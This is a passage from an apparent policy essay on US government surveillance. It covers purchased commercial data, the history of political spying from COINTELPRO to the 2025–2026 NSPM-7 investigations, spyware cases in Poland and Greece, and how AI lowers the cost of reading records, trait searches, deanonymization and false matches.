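These duties depend on what counts as sensitive. A purchased dataset qualifies if it contains a "substantial volume" of identifiable information about Americans. It also qualifies if it contains more than a trivial amount of information on matters such as their religion, health or political opinions, or on activities that reveal a pattern of life over an extended period. Reason's *Here's How the CIA Plans To Use Your Ad Tracking Data* and Just Security object mainly that each agency applies these tests to its own purchases.

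If a broker offers two hours of movements for 500 American phones, one agency might consider 500 people a substantial volume, and another might not. Two hours is probably not an extended period, although two hours of location data was enough to count as a search under the Constitution in *Chatrie*. An agency that wants the data quickly has a reason to choose the narrower reading, and nobody outside the executive branch would review its choice. The framework requires an agency to explain its choice to ODNI if it knows that another agency classed similar data as sensitive, which is useful when two agencies buy from the same broker.

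The revised framework treats a phone's location over an extended period as identifiable information if other data can tie it to a person. Just Security's other complaint, that the framework does not list even location tracking as sensitive, is therefore slightly unfair. But identifiable information still counts as sensitive only in a substantial volume, and the framework does not specify a number.

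Agencies also choose their own safeguards for sensitive data. The framework's options include additional training, which would do little to stop the sort of misuse that occurred at CBP. The framework would not have applied there anyway, because CBP, ICE and the Secret Service are not part of the intelligence community.

### The argument for buying, and the bills against it

Supporters of the purchases argue that American agencies should be able to buy what everyone else can. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, answered Wyden at the March hearing that "the key words are commercially available," according to TechSpot. Foreign intelligence services can buy from American brokers through front companies. Researchers at Duke University found that three of ten major brokers advertised data that could identify American military personnel. An agency that can't look at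 this market will have trouble understanding what the data for sale reveals.

ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) calls the data "invaluable" and cites commercial satellite images, which helped the United States warn its allies that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine. According to the 2022 report, DHS analysts used a database of academic papers to find foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown ties to their countries' militaries, and the National Security Agency used commercial records to trace 49 more internet addresses connected with a hacking tool. DHS also told the advisers that commercial databases of names and addresses reduce the risk of mistaking one person for another, which protects innocent people.

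These are good reasons to let agencies buy commercial information. None of them involves tracking an American's phone, so they are weak evidence for the purchases critics most want to stop. The advisers urged the agencies to publish more examples, and Patel told senators that purchased data had produced "valuable intelligence." He may be right, but an agency that wants the public to accept warrantless tracking needs to show at least one case where the tracking helped and getting a warrant would have taken too long.

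The argument about foreign buyers also supports a different remedy, which is to protect people by limiting what brokers may sell to anyone. If a hostile state can buy the movements of American soldiers, the FBI does not make them safer by buying the same records. Private buyers can do harm too, and the advisers mention a priest exposed through data from the dating app Grindr. Still, it makes sense to hold the government to a stricter rule because other buyers can't arrest, tax or deport the people they track.

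The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate never took it up, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, which also has sponsors from both parties, would close the same gap and require warrants for searches of Americans' communications in Section 702 data. Its supporters hoped to attach it to a renewal of Section 702, but Congress let that law expire on June 12, 2026. Surveillance can continue until the court's existing approvals run out in March 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argued in August that this gave Congress time to consider reform without a deadline. The lack of a deadline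 also removed the pressure to vote. The bill had not passed as of August, and if it is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A ban on buying data that an agency would need a court's permission to demand has the advantage of expanding as courts require permission for more data. After *Chatrie*, it would presumably cover a few hours of location data as well as a week. It would do less about records that agencies can demand without asking a judge. For example, ICE has sent customs summonses, which are meant for investigating illegal imports and unpaid duties, to a youth soccer league in Texas and an elementary school in Georgia, according to a Wired investigation that Villegas Bravo cites.

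## When surveillance is turned on political opponents

An officer who tracks a former partner harms her and the people close to her. Officials who spy on their critics do wider damage, because people who fear an informant or a file may stop attending meetings, giving money or running for office, leaving voters with fewer choices.

### The FBI and the Army before 1971

The fullest account of political surveillance in the United States comes from a Senate committee that Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, led in 1975 and 1976. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), all six administrations from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, four Democratic and two Republican, allowed agencies to gather political intelligence, and some asked for it. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defense policy.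 Lyndon Johnson had it check the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election.

In the worst program, COINTELPRO ("counterintelligence program"), the FBI secretly tried to disrupt domestic groups. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counts 2,370 actions that the bureau approved between 1956 and 1971 against the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, and what it called white hate groups, black nationalists and the New Left. Some actions were trivial, such as mailing newspaper articles to activists to change their minds. In others, agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, falsely identified members of violent groups as police informers, and used a tax audit to distract a professor from politics. The FBI also bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with a note, which he and his advisers read as a threat to release the tape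 unless he killed himself.

The bureau faced real threats. Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers, and FBI informants prevented some violence, including a plan to ambush police officers. But the bureau defined its targets loosely. It listed King's nonviolent organization as a "hate group," and nobody there could define the New Left except as "more or less an attitude." In 1970, Tom Charles Huston coordinated an effort to get intelligence agencies more freedom to spy illegally at home. He later told senators that officials who spy this way go from "the kid with a bomb" to the kid with a picket sign, and then to "the kid with the bumper sticker of the opposing candidate."

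The Army's surveillance expanded in much the same way. It wanted information on any community that might have a riot, and its agents took that to include almost any political activity. According to Just Security, the program had about 1,500 agents, kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, and infiltrated civil rights, antiwar and women's groups. Agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington, D.C., because they suspected a local "dissident" might be there. The Army also kept files on a senator and a congressman who had taken part in peaceful political meetings.

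This effort produced few results. Congress's auditors estimated that of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, 1.3 percent, or about 230, led to a conviction. The bureau learned of any activity in advance, legal or illegal, in about 2 percent. The FBI complained that these figures left out investigations of groups. The auditors replied that they had sampled those files too and found that the bureau generally had no advance knowledge of violence.

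### Missing rules and broken rules

In some of these programs officials broke the law, and in others there was hardly any law to break.

| Practice | Rule at the time | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| CIA mail opening, 1953–1973 | Illegal | Opened nearly 250,000 letters, knowing it was illegal |
| Warrantless wiretaps, from 1940 | The attorney general had to approve each one in writing beforehand | Repeatedly ignored this and got approval afterward |
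| Hidden microphones, before 1965 | None for certain kinds of case | Relied on the FBI's own restraint |
| COINTELPRO, 1956–1971 | No statute defined or limited the program | Hid it from outsiders, and may have committed crimes in some actions |
| Army files, mid-1960s to 1971 | No statute clearly allowed or banned them | Collected them until a former officer went public |

The mail program ran for twenty years despite a clear ban, but nobody outside the agencies enforced that ban. The program is still the best evidence for people who doubt that law can contain surveillance. CIA officials worried about the "flap" if the public found out, but not about breaking the law. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, testified that he never heard anyone ask whether a plan was lawful. The Church Committee blamed presidents and attorneys general who gave broad orders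 and then did not supervise, and a Congress that seldom asked what its money paid for.

When one method is restricted, officials may turn to a worse one. FBI witnesses said they had turned to COINTELPRO partly because Supreme Court rulings had made it nearly impossible to prosecute Communists. The rulings protected people from prosecution, but nobody had limited what agents could do to them outside court.

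Disclosures by outsiders ended both the Army program and COINTELPRO. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, described the Army's files in a January 1970 magazine article. In March 1971, burglars stole documents from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed them to newspapers. The FBI closed COINTELPRO the next month. The courts did less to stop the surveillance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to dismiss a suit by people the Army had watched, holding that the mere existence of the surveillance was not an injury they could sue over.

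### Whether the reforms ended it

Defenders of today's agencies object, with good reason, that all this happened before modern oversight. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, set up permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 required agencies to get a special court's approval for foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the country. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976 that tied the FBI's domestic investigations to evidence of crime. Nothing on the scale of COINTELPRO has come to light at the FBI since.

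A 2010 review by the Justice Department's inspector general gives the objection some more support. It covered FBI investigations of antiwar, environmental and animal-rights groups from 2001 to 2006. He concluded that agents had not chosen these groups for their views, although they had opened some cases on thin evidence. Once, a supervisor sent a new agent to an antiwar rally in Pittsburgh largely to give him something to do on a slow day, and the FBI later gave Congress an inaccurate explanation of why he was there. This conduct was careless and then dishonest, but far less serious than trying to break up marriages.

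But the executive branch can loosen many of these protections by itself. Levi's guidelines were never a statute, and the version Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued in 2008 lets agents open an "assessment" without specific facts pointing to a crime. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* that even the Privacy Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight. FBI staff have also improperly searched Section 702 data for protesters and politicians. Most of the reforms applied only to federal agencies.

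Since 1985, a court settlement with political activists had barred New York City's police from investigating political activity without specific information about a crime. A three-member panel that included a civilian had to approve each investigation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the department argued that these rules would keep it from finding terrorists before they struck, and in 2003 a federal judge relaxed them.

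A police unit then mapped the city's Muslim communities. Plainclothes officers visited cafés, bookstores and other businesses to look for people from 28 "ancestries of interest," nearly all from places with many Muslims, and wrote down what customers said about the news. Elsewhere in the department, informants reported on sermons, and an undercover officer went on a rafting trip with Muslim college students and noted how often they prayed. Associated Press reporters exposed the program in 2011.

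City officials said that anyone may sit in a café and listen, and that a map of where a terrorist might hide could save time in an emergency. New Jersey's attorney general found in 2012 that the department's operations in his state had broken no state law. That same year, Thomas Galati, who commanded the intelligence division, testified that conversations in the unit's reports had not produced a single lead since he took charge in 2006. His testimony doesn't cover the rest of the department's counterterrorism work, but it is strong evidence about this unit because he had good reason to name a success. The department disbanded the unit in 2014, and a later settlement put a civilian back on the committee that reviews such investigations.

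### Critics of the administration in 2025 and 2026

On September 25, 2025, fifteen days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). The memorandum, published by the White House as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), cites Kirk's murder, two attempts on Trump's life and a shooting at an ICE facility in Dallas the day before the signing. It orders the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate political violence and the people who recruit for it, organize it or fund it. The investigations concern federal crimes, and agencies must follow existing law. Supporters can fairly say that the violence was real and that police routinely trace funding in organized crime cases.

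Critics worry most about how agents will decide where to look. In NSPM-7, Trump lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the "common threads" behind the violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. He also tells the attorney general to identify motivations that violent groups share, and to treat politically motivated trespass as a domestic terrorism priority. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone tried to limit federal agents to investigating illegal conduct rather than opinions, and the Church Committee later endorsed his rule. NSPM-7 still officially targets crime, but it treats opinions as clues. Opinions are a poor guide to who will become violent, since millions of Americans dislike capitalism and very few of them will ever commit such violence.

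In *The Trump administration's global campaign against 'radical left terrorism'*, Haas (2026) calls the memorandum a major shift in counterterrorism policy, which used to target mainly foreign threats. In *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, Jindia and Benavidez (2026) accept that the memorandum gives the government no new powers, but say that agencies have used it to watch people engaged in protected speech. Brown (2026) notes in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* that the FBI asked Congress this year to fund work against networks it described in nearly the same terms as the memorandum.

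The best-documented case is in Minnesota. In January 2026, during protests in Minneapolis against a wave of immigration arrests, federal agents shot dead Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Four days later, Homeland Security began the first of two surveillance campaigns, according to Novara Media's *US Immigration Agents Caught Spying on Leftwing Activists* (2026), which cites The New York Times. The Associated Press' *Documents show federal surveillance operation in Minnesota targeted progressive groups, unions* (2026), which draws on court documents from August, reports that officials named the undercover program Operation Puppet Master and aimed it at what they called a network of conspirators.

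*Homeland Security investigated Minnesota labor unions for antifa ties* (Cathell, 2026) reports that agents posed as anti-deportation activists during a "terrorist financing" inquiry, part of a conspiracy case about antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement. The government describes this as a criminal investigation. The BL:UF's *This Order Was Sold as Stopping Political Violence* (2026) adds that agents obtained years of bank records from two unions and a youth climate group. They also drew up a chart of 18 "conspirators" that included the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and a small Minneapolis bicycle repair shop. As of September, prosecutors had not charged any of these organizations.

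Examining a union's accounts would be ordinary police work if agents had evidence that the union was paying for assaults on officers. A chart that puts a union federation and a bicycle shop in one conspiracy makes it harder to believe that they had such evidence, though they may have had reasons that aren't in the public filings. Federal law does not require a warrant to send an undercover agent to a meeting, so nobody outside the executive branch had to weigh those reasons first. The reported methods were also old. In a sample of FBI domestic intelligence cases from the 1970s, 83 percent involved informants and only 5 percent involved electronic surveillance.

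The evidence for a database of protesters is weaker. In January 2026, a federal agent in Maine told a woman who was filming him that the government had "a nice little database" and now considered her a domestic terrorist. Homeland Security said that no such database existed. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE denies having a protester database*, found a letter to Congress in which ICE's departing head said the agency collects data on people it suspects of potentially unlawful activity, which could include protesters. The Intercept (2026) is suing for the records. Officials have therefore admitted to collecting information on some protesters, but the public doesn't know whether they store it in a searchable database. Critics also fear that agencies will use AI with license plate records and purchased phone location data to map the whole opposition. Local police have searched license plate reader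 data in connection with protests, but there is no public evidence of a federal program of that kind.

The government openly watches foreigners' political speech. In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student visas to make their social media accounts public, and in August it said it continuously reviews all 55 million holders of American visas. Officials say a visa is a privilege and that they are looking for security threats and lawbreakers. Most of the student visas they revoked in the first half of 2025 do seem to have involved arrests or overstays.

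But a trial in Boston that summer showed that officials had also considered people's speech. An ICE official testified that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names and written reports on up to about 200 of them. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. One report was on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in a student newspaper about her university's response to the war in Gaza. The State Department revoked her visa, and she spent six weeks in detention. The government denied having any policy of deporting people for their opinions. In September 2025 Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by using their immigration powers to suppress pro-Palestinian speech. This was political targeting, and it happened even though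 the Constitution prohibited it.

### Spyware in Poland and Greece

Poland and Greece are useful tests of whether a surveillance law is enough to prevent abuse. Both are democracies in the European Union that required a judge or prosecutor to approve phone surveillance. In each country, someone still targeted the opposition with spyware, which takes over a phone so that the operator can read encrypted messages and turn on the microphone.

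In 2019 Krzysztof Brejza was running the Polish opposition's campaign for parliament. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone hacked his phone 33 times that year with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. State television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages during the campaign. Jarosław Kaczyński, who led the ruling party, confirmed in 2022 that Poland had Pegasus. He denied that anyone had used it against the opposition and said courts and prosecutors supervised its use.

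After Kaczyński's party lost power, the new justice minister reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Most of them were probably not political targets, since the same agencies investigate terrorism, spying and corruption. But court approval was a limited check, because judges saw only what the agencies chose to show them and often did not know that Pegasus was involved. In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland's surveillance law did not adequately protect people's privacy.

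In Greece, the intelligence service tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament, in late 2021, while he was running to lead the country's third-largest party. A prosecutor had approved the tap. In September 2021, someone had also sent him a link that would have installed Predator spyware. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis, whose office supervised the service, said that the tap was legal but wrong and that he had not known about it. The head of the service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned. The government denies ever using Predator, and in 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence that any state agency had used it.

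Greece's data protection authority identified 87 people targeted with Predator spyware, and the intelligence service had also tapped 27 of them. The service obtained more than 15,000 surveillance orders in 2021, in a country of over ten million people, so if the two lists were unrelated, one would expect no overlap. Ministers, journalists and generals are targets for more than one kind of spy, so the overlap doesn't prove a connection, but it is hard to explain as a coincidence.

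Greek politicians also weakened a guardrail while someone was trying to use it. In 2020 Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist who covered banking, asked the independent communications-privacy authority whether the state had tapped his phone. It had, but while his request was pending, parliament barred the authority from telling people about national-security taps. Koukakis learned of the tap from reporters, and a Citizen Lab test found Predator spyware on his phone. In 2024 Greece's highest administrative court ruled the ban unconstitutional.

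### Face recognition and unrest in China

The Polish and Greek scandals came out because journalists, courts and rival parties could investigate the government. In China none of them can do so freely, and the police have bought a great deal of face-recognition technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest leads to such purchases and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They used place and date to match 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that public security agencies had awarded to face-recognition companies.

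To answer the first question, the study compared each prefecture, roughly a city and its surroundings, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. By the study's averages, that means about 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts, on top of the usual 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

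It is harder to tell whether the software worked, because places with more unrest buy more of it. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which makes unrest more or less likely on a given day and doesn't depend on what the police own. In prefectures with one standard deviation more face-recognition contracts, weather that favors unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by half. Contracts with other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign of better-run local government.

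The one-quarter estimate is uncertain. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. Purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, and the places that bought the most may also have cracked down in ways the study did not measure. Censors may have kept some unrest out of the news, although the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of incident. The contracts show what the police bought, but not whether officers used it on protesters. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They found that police agencies hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

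## What AI changes in search and profiling

Nearly all the abuse on record began with a person choosing whom to look up. A police chief looked up his former girlfriend's license plate, and FBI officials chose to target Martin Luther King Jr. AI can read far more of what an agency has collected than its staff could, and it can suggest whom to look at. The older record is therefore a good guide to only some of the risks.

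### The price of following someone

For most of history, the expense of surveillance protected most people from it. Justice Samuel Alito made this point in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case in which police had used a GPS device to track a suspect's car for 28 days. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy "were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical."

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put prices on those practical protections. They assumed that the FBI needs five cars, each with one agent, to follow a car without its driver noticing. At $50 an hour for each agent and $5 an hour for each car, this costs $275 an hour. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and two agents an hour to remove, and has a monthly fee of $40. Phone companies charged different rates for locating a customer's phone.

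| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the phone company | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

Bankston and Soltani used these figures to derive a rule for courts, under which a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but the rule explains why the Supreme Court treated beepers and GPS differently. A beeper cut the cost of following a car by about 60 percent, and GPS cut it by more than 99 percent. One objection is that the Constitution doesn't forbid police to become efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome efficiency, but that a sudden large increase in police power needs a new legal limit.

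Their figures cover the cost of collecting locations but not the cost of going through the results, which in 2014 was mostly a job for people. An agency could gather the messages of a million people but could never have hired enough staff to read them, and language models can now do that reading.

Suppose one person's emails, messages, posts and transcribed calls total 10,000 words a day, or 3.65 million a year. AI companies charge for text by the token, which Anthropic's *Pricing* page estimates at about 0.75 English words, so a year's text is roughly 4.9 million tokens. If a model also writes a 500-word summary each day, that adds about 240,000 tokens of output. The table compares the model's cost, at the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, with the cost of an agent at $50 an hour, Bankston and Soltani's figure, who reads 250 words a minute and writes nothing.

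| Reader | Price | Cost of one person's year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 per million tokens in, $0.50 out | $0.61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 in, $10 out | $12.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 in, $50 out | $60.83 |
| Human agent | $50 an hour | $12,167 |

The AI figures are for an agency that already has the text, pays the list price and has the model read everything once. They exclude storage, secure servers, staff, and any extra reasoning the model does before it answers, which could add a good deal. Speech also costs more to process than text. At the $0.0045 a minute listed for transcription on OpenAI's *Pricing* page, transcribing 10,000 spoken words a day would cost about $110 a year, or 180 times the cost of having Luna read and summarize the result. Luna is also a small model. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a lower-tier product for common tasks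 that need less intelligence, at half the price of its predecessor or less. An agency might use it for a first pass and send anything interesting to a better model.

Even if all this makes the real cost ten times higher, Luna would still cost about 1/2,000 as much as the agent. At list prices, Luna could read a year of text from 100,000 people, roughly the number in the Army's 1960s files, for about $61,000. It could not replace the Army's agents entirely, because many of them went to meetings in disguise, as federal agents did again in Minnesota in 2026.

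The labor that AI saves matters much less for personal misuse than for political surveillance. Officers could already look up a former partner's plate in a few seconds, and those who didn't were held back by conscience or the fear of getting caught. The record of stalking by police therefore probably applies to AI systems without much change. The record of political surveillance is more likely to understate the risk, because agencies that spied on whole movements had to pay people to do the watching.

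### Starting from a trait

Older databases mostly answered questions about a known person, plate or phone number. AI lets an officer start with a description instead.

In a vehicle search, software labels each photographed car with its make, model, color and other features, and the officer filters by those labels. In 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and had no plate number. According to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), Flock's system found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

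Face search software converts a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with the one for every photo in a database, and returns the closest photos, each with a score. Some systems return the closest faces even when the person in the picture isn't in the database. Several American cities have banned police from using these searches, though some officers have found ways around the bans.

The newest kind of search lets an analyst ask a question in plain language. Earlier platforms joined datasets by matching a shared detail, such as a name or phone number. According to Just Security, ICE used a tool from the data company Palantir this way to find unknown connections between people. Analysts first had to sort the information into categories. A language model can process reports, posts and transcripts as they are, and match records that describe the same person even if they share no name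 or number. An analyst can then ask who in the data is likely to attend a protest against ICE or organize a rally against abortion.

Police have always worked from descriptions, and they should be able to use a witness's memory of a red car. A description of a getaway car is tied to a crime, a place and a time, which limit how many people the search can affect. Officers in San Diego went wrong by neglecting the place and the time. A search for people who hold certain opinions has no such limits and need not involve a crime.

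Searching for a trait instead of a person also changes the order of events. An officer who looks up a suspect must already have some reason for choosing that person, even a weak one, and a judge or auditor can ask for it later. An officer who searches for a trait gets a list of people first, and everyone on it looks a little suspicious because they matched the search.

AI also makes it possible to search for people using vague categories. FBI agents once had to decide for themselves whom a label as loose as "New Left" covered. With an AI model, an analyst could enter the same phrase as a search term and get back a list of names, perhaps with a plausible explanation beside each. The list would look much more rigorous than the vague term used to produce it, and the analyst might never examine how the model had applied that term.

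Some trait searches are worthwhile. Just Security accepts that they may help intelligence work, and an analyst looking for front companies that buy missile parts has to start from a pattern because nobody knows their names yet. Under a reasonable rule, whether a search is allowed would depend on what unlawful act it concerns and how many uninvolved people it would expose. The Supreme Court left similar questions open in *Chatrie*, the geofence case. No judge has to consider either factor when an agency runs a trait search on data it has bought.

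### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who fear the government can write under a pseudonym. Investigators could unmask many of them from clues about where they lived and worked, but this took hours for each account, so few tried.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people from their online posts. Their first experiment used 338 people who post on Hacker News, a technology forum, and who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which let the researchers check the results. The researchers had a model summarize each person's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the description to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to guess in the remaining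 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A second experiment was smaller but more realistic, because its subjects were supposed to be anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those correct, though they could not be sure because they had no record of the scientists' real identities.

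For larger groups, the researchers built a pipeline that didn't search the web. A model extracted identifying details from each account, software found the most similar profiles in a large pool, and a second model reasoned about which of them, if any, belonged to the same person. When the pipeline was set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. An older statistical method linked 0.1 percent. Most of the gain came from the reasoning step; without it, the pipeline linked 4.4 percent. On a harder task, linking the same person's comments in different Reddit film communities, the pipeline found only 2.8 percent of the matches at the same 99 percent setting.

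The Reddit result is a reason not to read too much into the 67 percent figure. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say their test profiles were probably easier to identify than most. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses, 25 of 338 people or about 7 percent, should still hold for ordinary accounts. If so, the names the agent produced would be much less reliable than in the test. For example, if it correctly identified only 5 percent of careful users and still guessed wrong for 7 percent, about six in ten of the names would belong to someone else.

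A careful dissident may therefore still have a low chance of being correctly identified. But an agency could try to identify 10,000 anonymous critics for $10,000 to $40,000. Even a 5 percent success rate would give it 500 correct names, along with about 700 wrong ones.

Models can also guess political views from text and photographs. Just Security cites studies in which they accurately inferred ideology from text that didn't state it. In 2021 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, tested face-recognition software on pictures of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. Given one liberal and one conservative, the software told them apart 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance and 55 percent for human judges. When the two people were the same age, sex and ethnicity, it was right 69 percent of the time. People had chosen these pictures themselves,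 so the software may have relied partly on pose and expression.

A guess that is right 72 percent of the time is useless to a prosecutor, but it might be good enough for an official deciding which visa applicants to question or which charities to audit. The official would never have to prove the guess, and the people wrongly picked would not know why.

### False matches

Errors harm people even when officers mean well. By July 2026, the Institute for Justice had found 27 cases in which fixed plate readers contributed to a wrongful stop, detention or arrest. Its list of errors has since grown to 36 entries. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realizing the mistake. In Sherwood, Arkansas, police held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back of the car.

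Cameras caused about a third of these mistakes. In the rest, officers entered the wrong information or misunderstood the system's output. CBS News found that machine and human errors are often mixed. Española, New Mexico, had one of each within about a month. Police there handcuffed a 12-year-old girl after a camera read the 2 on her sister's plate as a 7. They then held a 17-year-old at gunpoint on his way home from school after mistaking his car for a robbery suspect's.

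The list is surely incomplete, and it can't be used to calculate a rate. Regular reports from the oversight board in Oak Park, Illinois, come closer to showing one. In a typical period, police released the driver because of a problem with the data in at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. Oak Park is one suburb and its police made few such stops, but the institute found no regular public reports of this kind elsewhere.

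Nobody keeps an official count of wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches. The Washington Post had found at least eight in the United States by January 2025, and two more arrests that year bring the total to at least ten. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank crime in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited, according to The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*.

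Ten cases is a small number compared with how many searches police have run. Clearview AI, the best-known vendor, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used its software nearly a million times. But police often don't tell defendants that software picked them out, so some of those who pleaded guilty or spent a night in jail will never know it did. The Post also found that 15 of the 23 departments whose records it could examine had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence against them.

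Police usually check a face recognition match by asking a witness, but this check works badly. The software searches a huge collection of photos for the person who looks most like the suspect. If it picks the wrong person, that person will still look a lot like the suspect, and the witness may well choose them from a lineup. The detective then believes he has two pieces of evidence, although the witness's choice mostly repeats the software's match. In Detroit in 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking after the software matched her photo and a witness picked her from a photo lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

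Immigration agents now use face recognition on the street. In June 2025, 404 Media revealed that ICE was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with about 200 million government images. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. That same month, 404 Media reported that it had given two different wrong names for the same detained woman.

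The best argument for the app is that it can clear people quickly. A citizen who left her wallet at home might otherwise sit in a detention center until someone found her records. But the app protects people like her only if agents accept other evidence when it is wrong. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told his committee that a match was a "definitive" finding of someone's status, and that an agent could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it.

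Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust a computer over other evidence. EFF describes a stop in which a plate reader misread a 3 as a 7 and no officer checked the plate against the alert before acting on it. Speed makes this worse. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* notes that Flock's system sends armed officers matches and directions within seconds. It also describes the case of a driver named Upchurch, who sued the arresting officer and settled for $35,000.

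Analysts also have an incentive to act on warnings. Just Security points out that they may expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. Language models can add to the problem by giving answers that sound certain. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 percent. Newer models may do better, but an analyst has no easy way to tell when a fluent answer is wrong.

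Automation bias is most dangerous when the thing a system looks for is rare. Suppose a town's cameras read a million plates in a month, and 50 belong to wanted cars. If the system recognizes 93 percent of those, the accuracy Flock claims for reading plates, it produces about 46 correct alerts. A misread plate rarely matches one on the list, so suppose only one in 10,000 of the other cars sets off an alert. The system would still produce about 100 false alerts, more than twice the number of correct ones.

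*share of alerts that are false = 100 ÷ (100 + 46) ≈ 68%*

The system is right about 99.99 percent of innocent cars, but most of its alerts are still wrong. Something similar happened in Roseville, California, where misread plates caused 71 percent of the alerts. An officer can catch most of these errors by looking at the plate.

Suppose a model scans a million people to find those planning political violence, and ten of them are. If it correctly classifies 99 percent of the planners and 99 percent of everyone else, it will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 people who have planned nothing. An officer can check a license plate match by looking at the plate, but can't check someone's intentions that easily. The agency would have to investigate thousands of innocent people or keep them all on a list, and keeping the list takes less work.

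Better software will lower the error rate of each comparison, but easy searches of bigger databases mean many more comparisons. If a face-recognition system confuses only one pair of strangers in ten million, a search of 200 million photos, each of a different person, will still return about 20 wrong people. Future errors could therefore outnumber past ones even if the technology keeps improving.

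### AI as a check on misuse

AI's ability to read large volumes of records could also make surveillance safer by helping departments check their search logs. A log like Norfolk's, with 230,000 searches over two years, is too long for most departments to check by hand.

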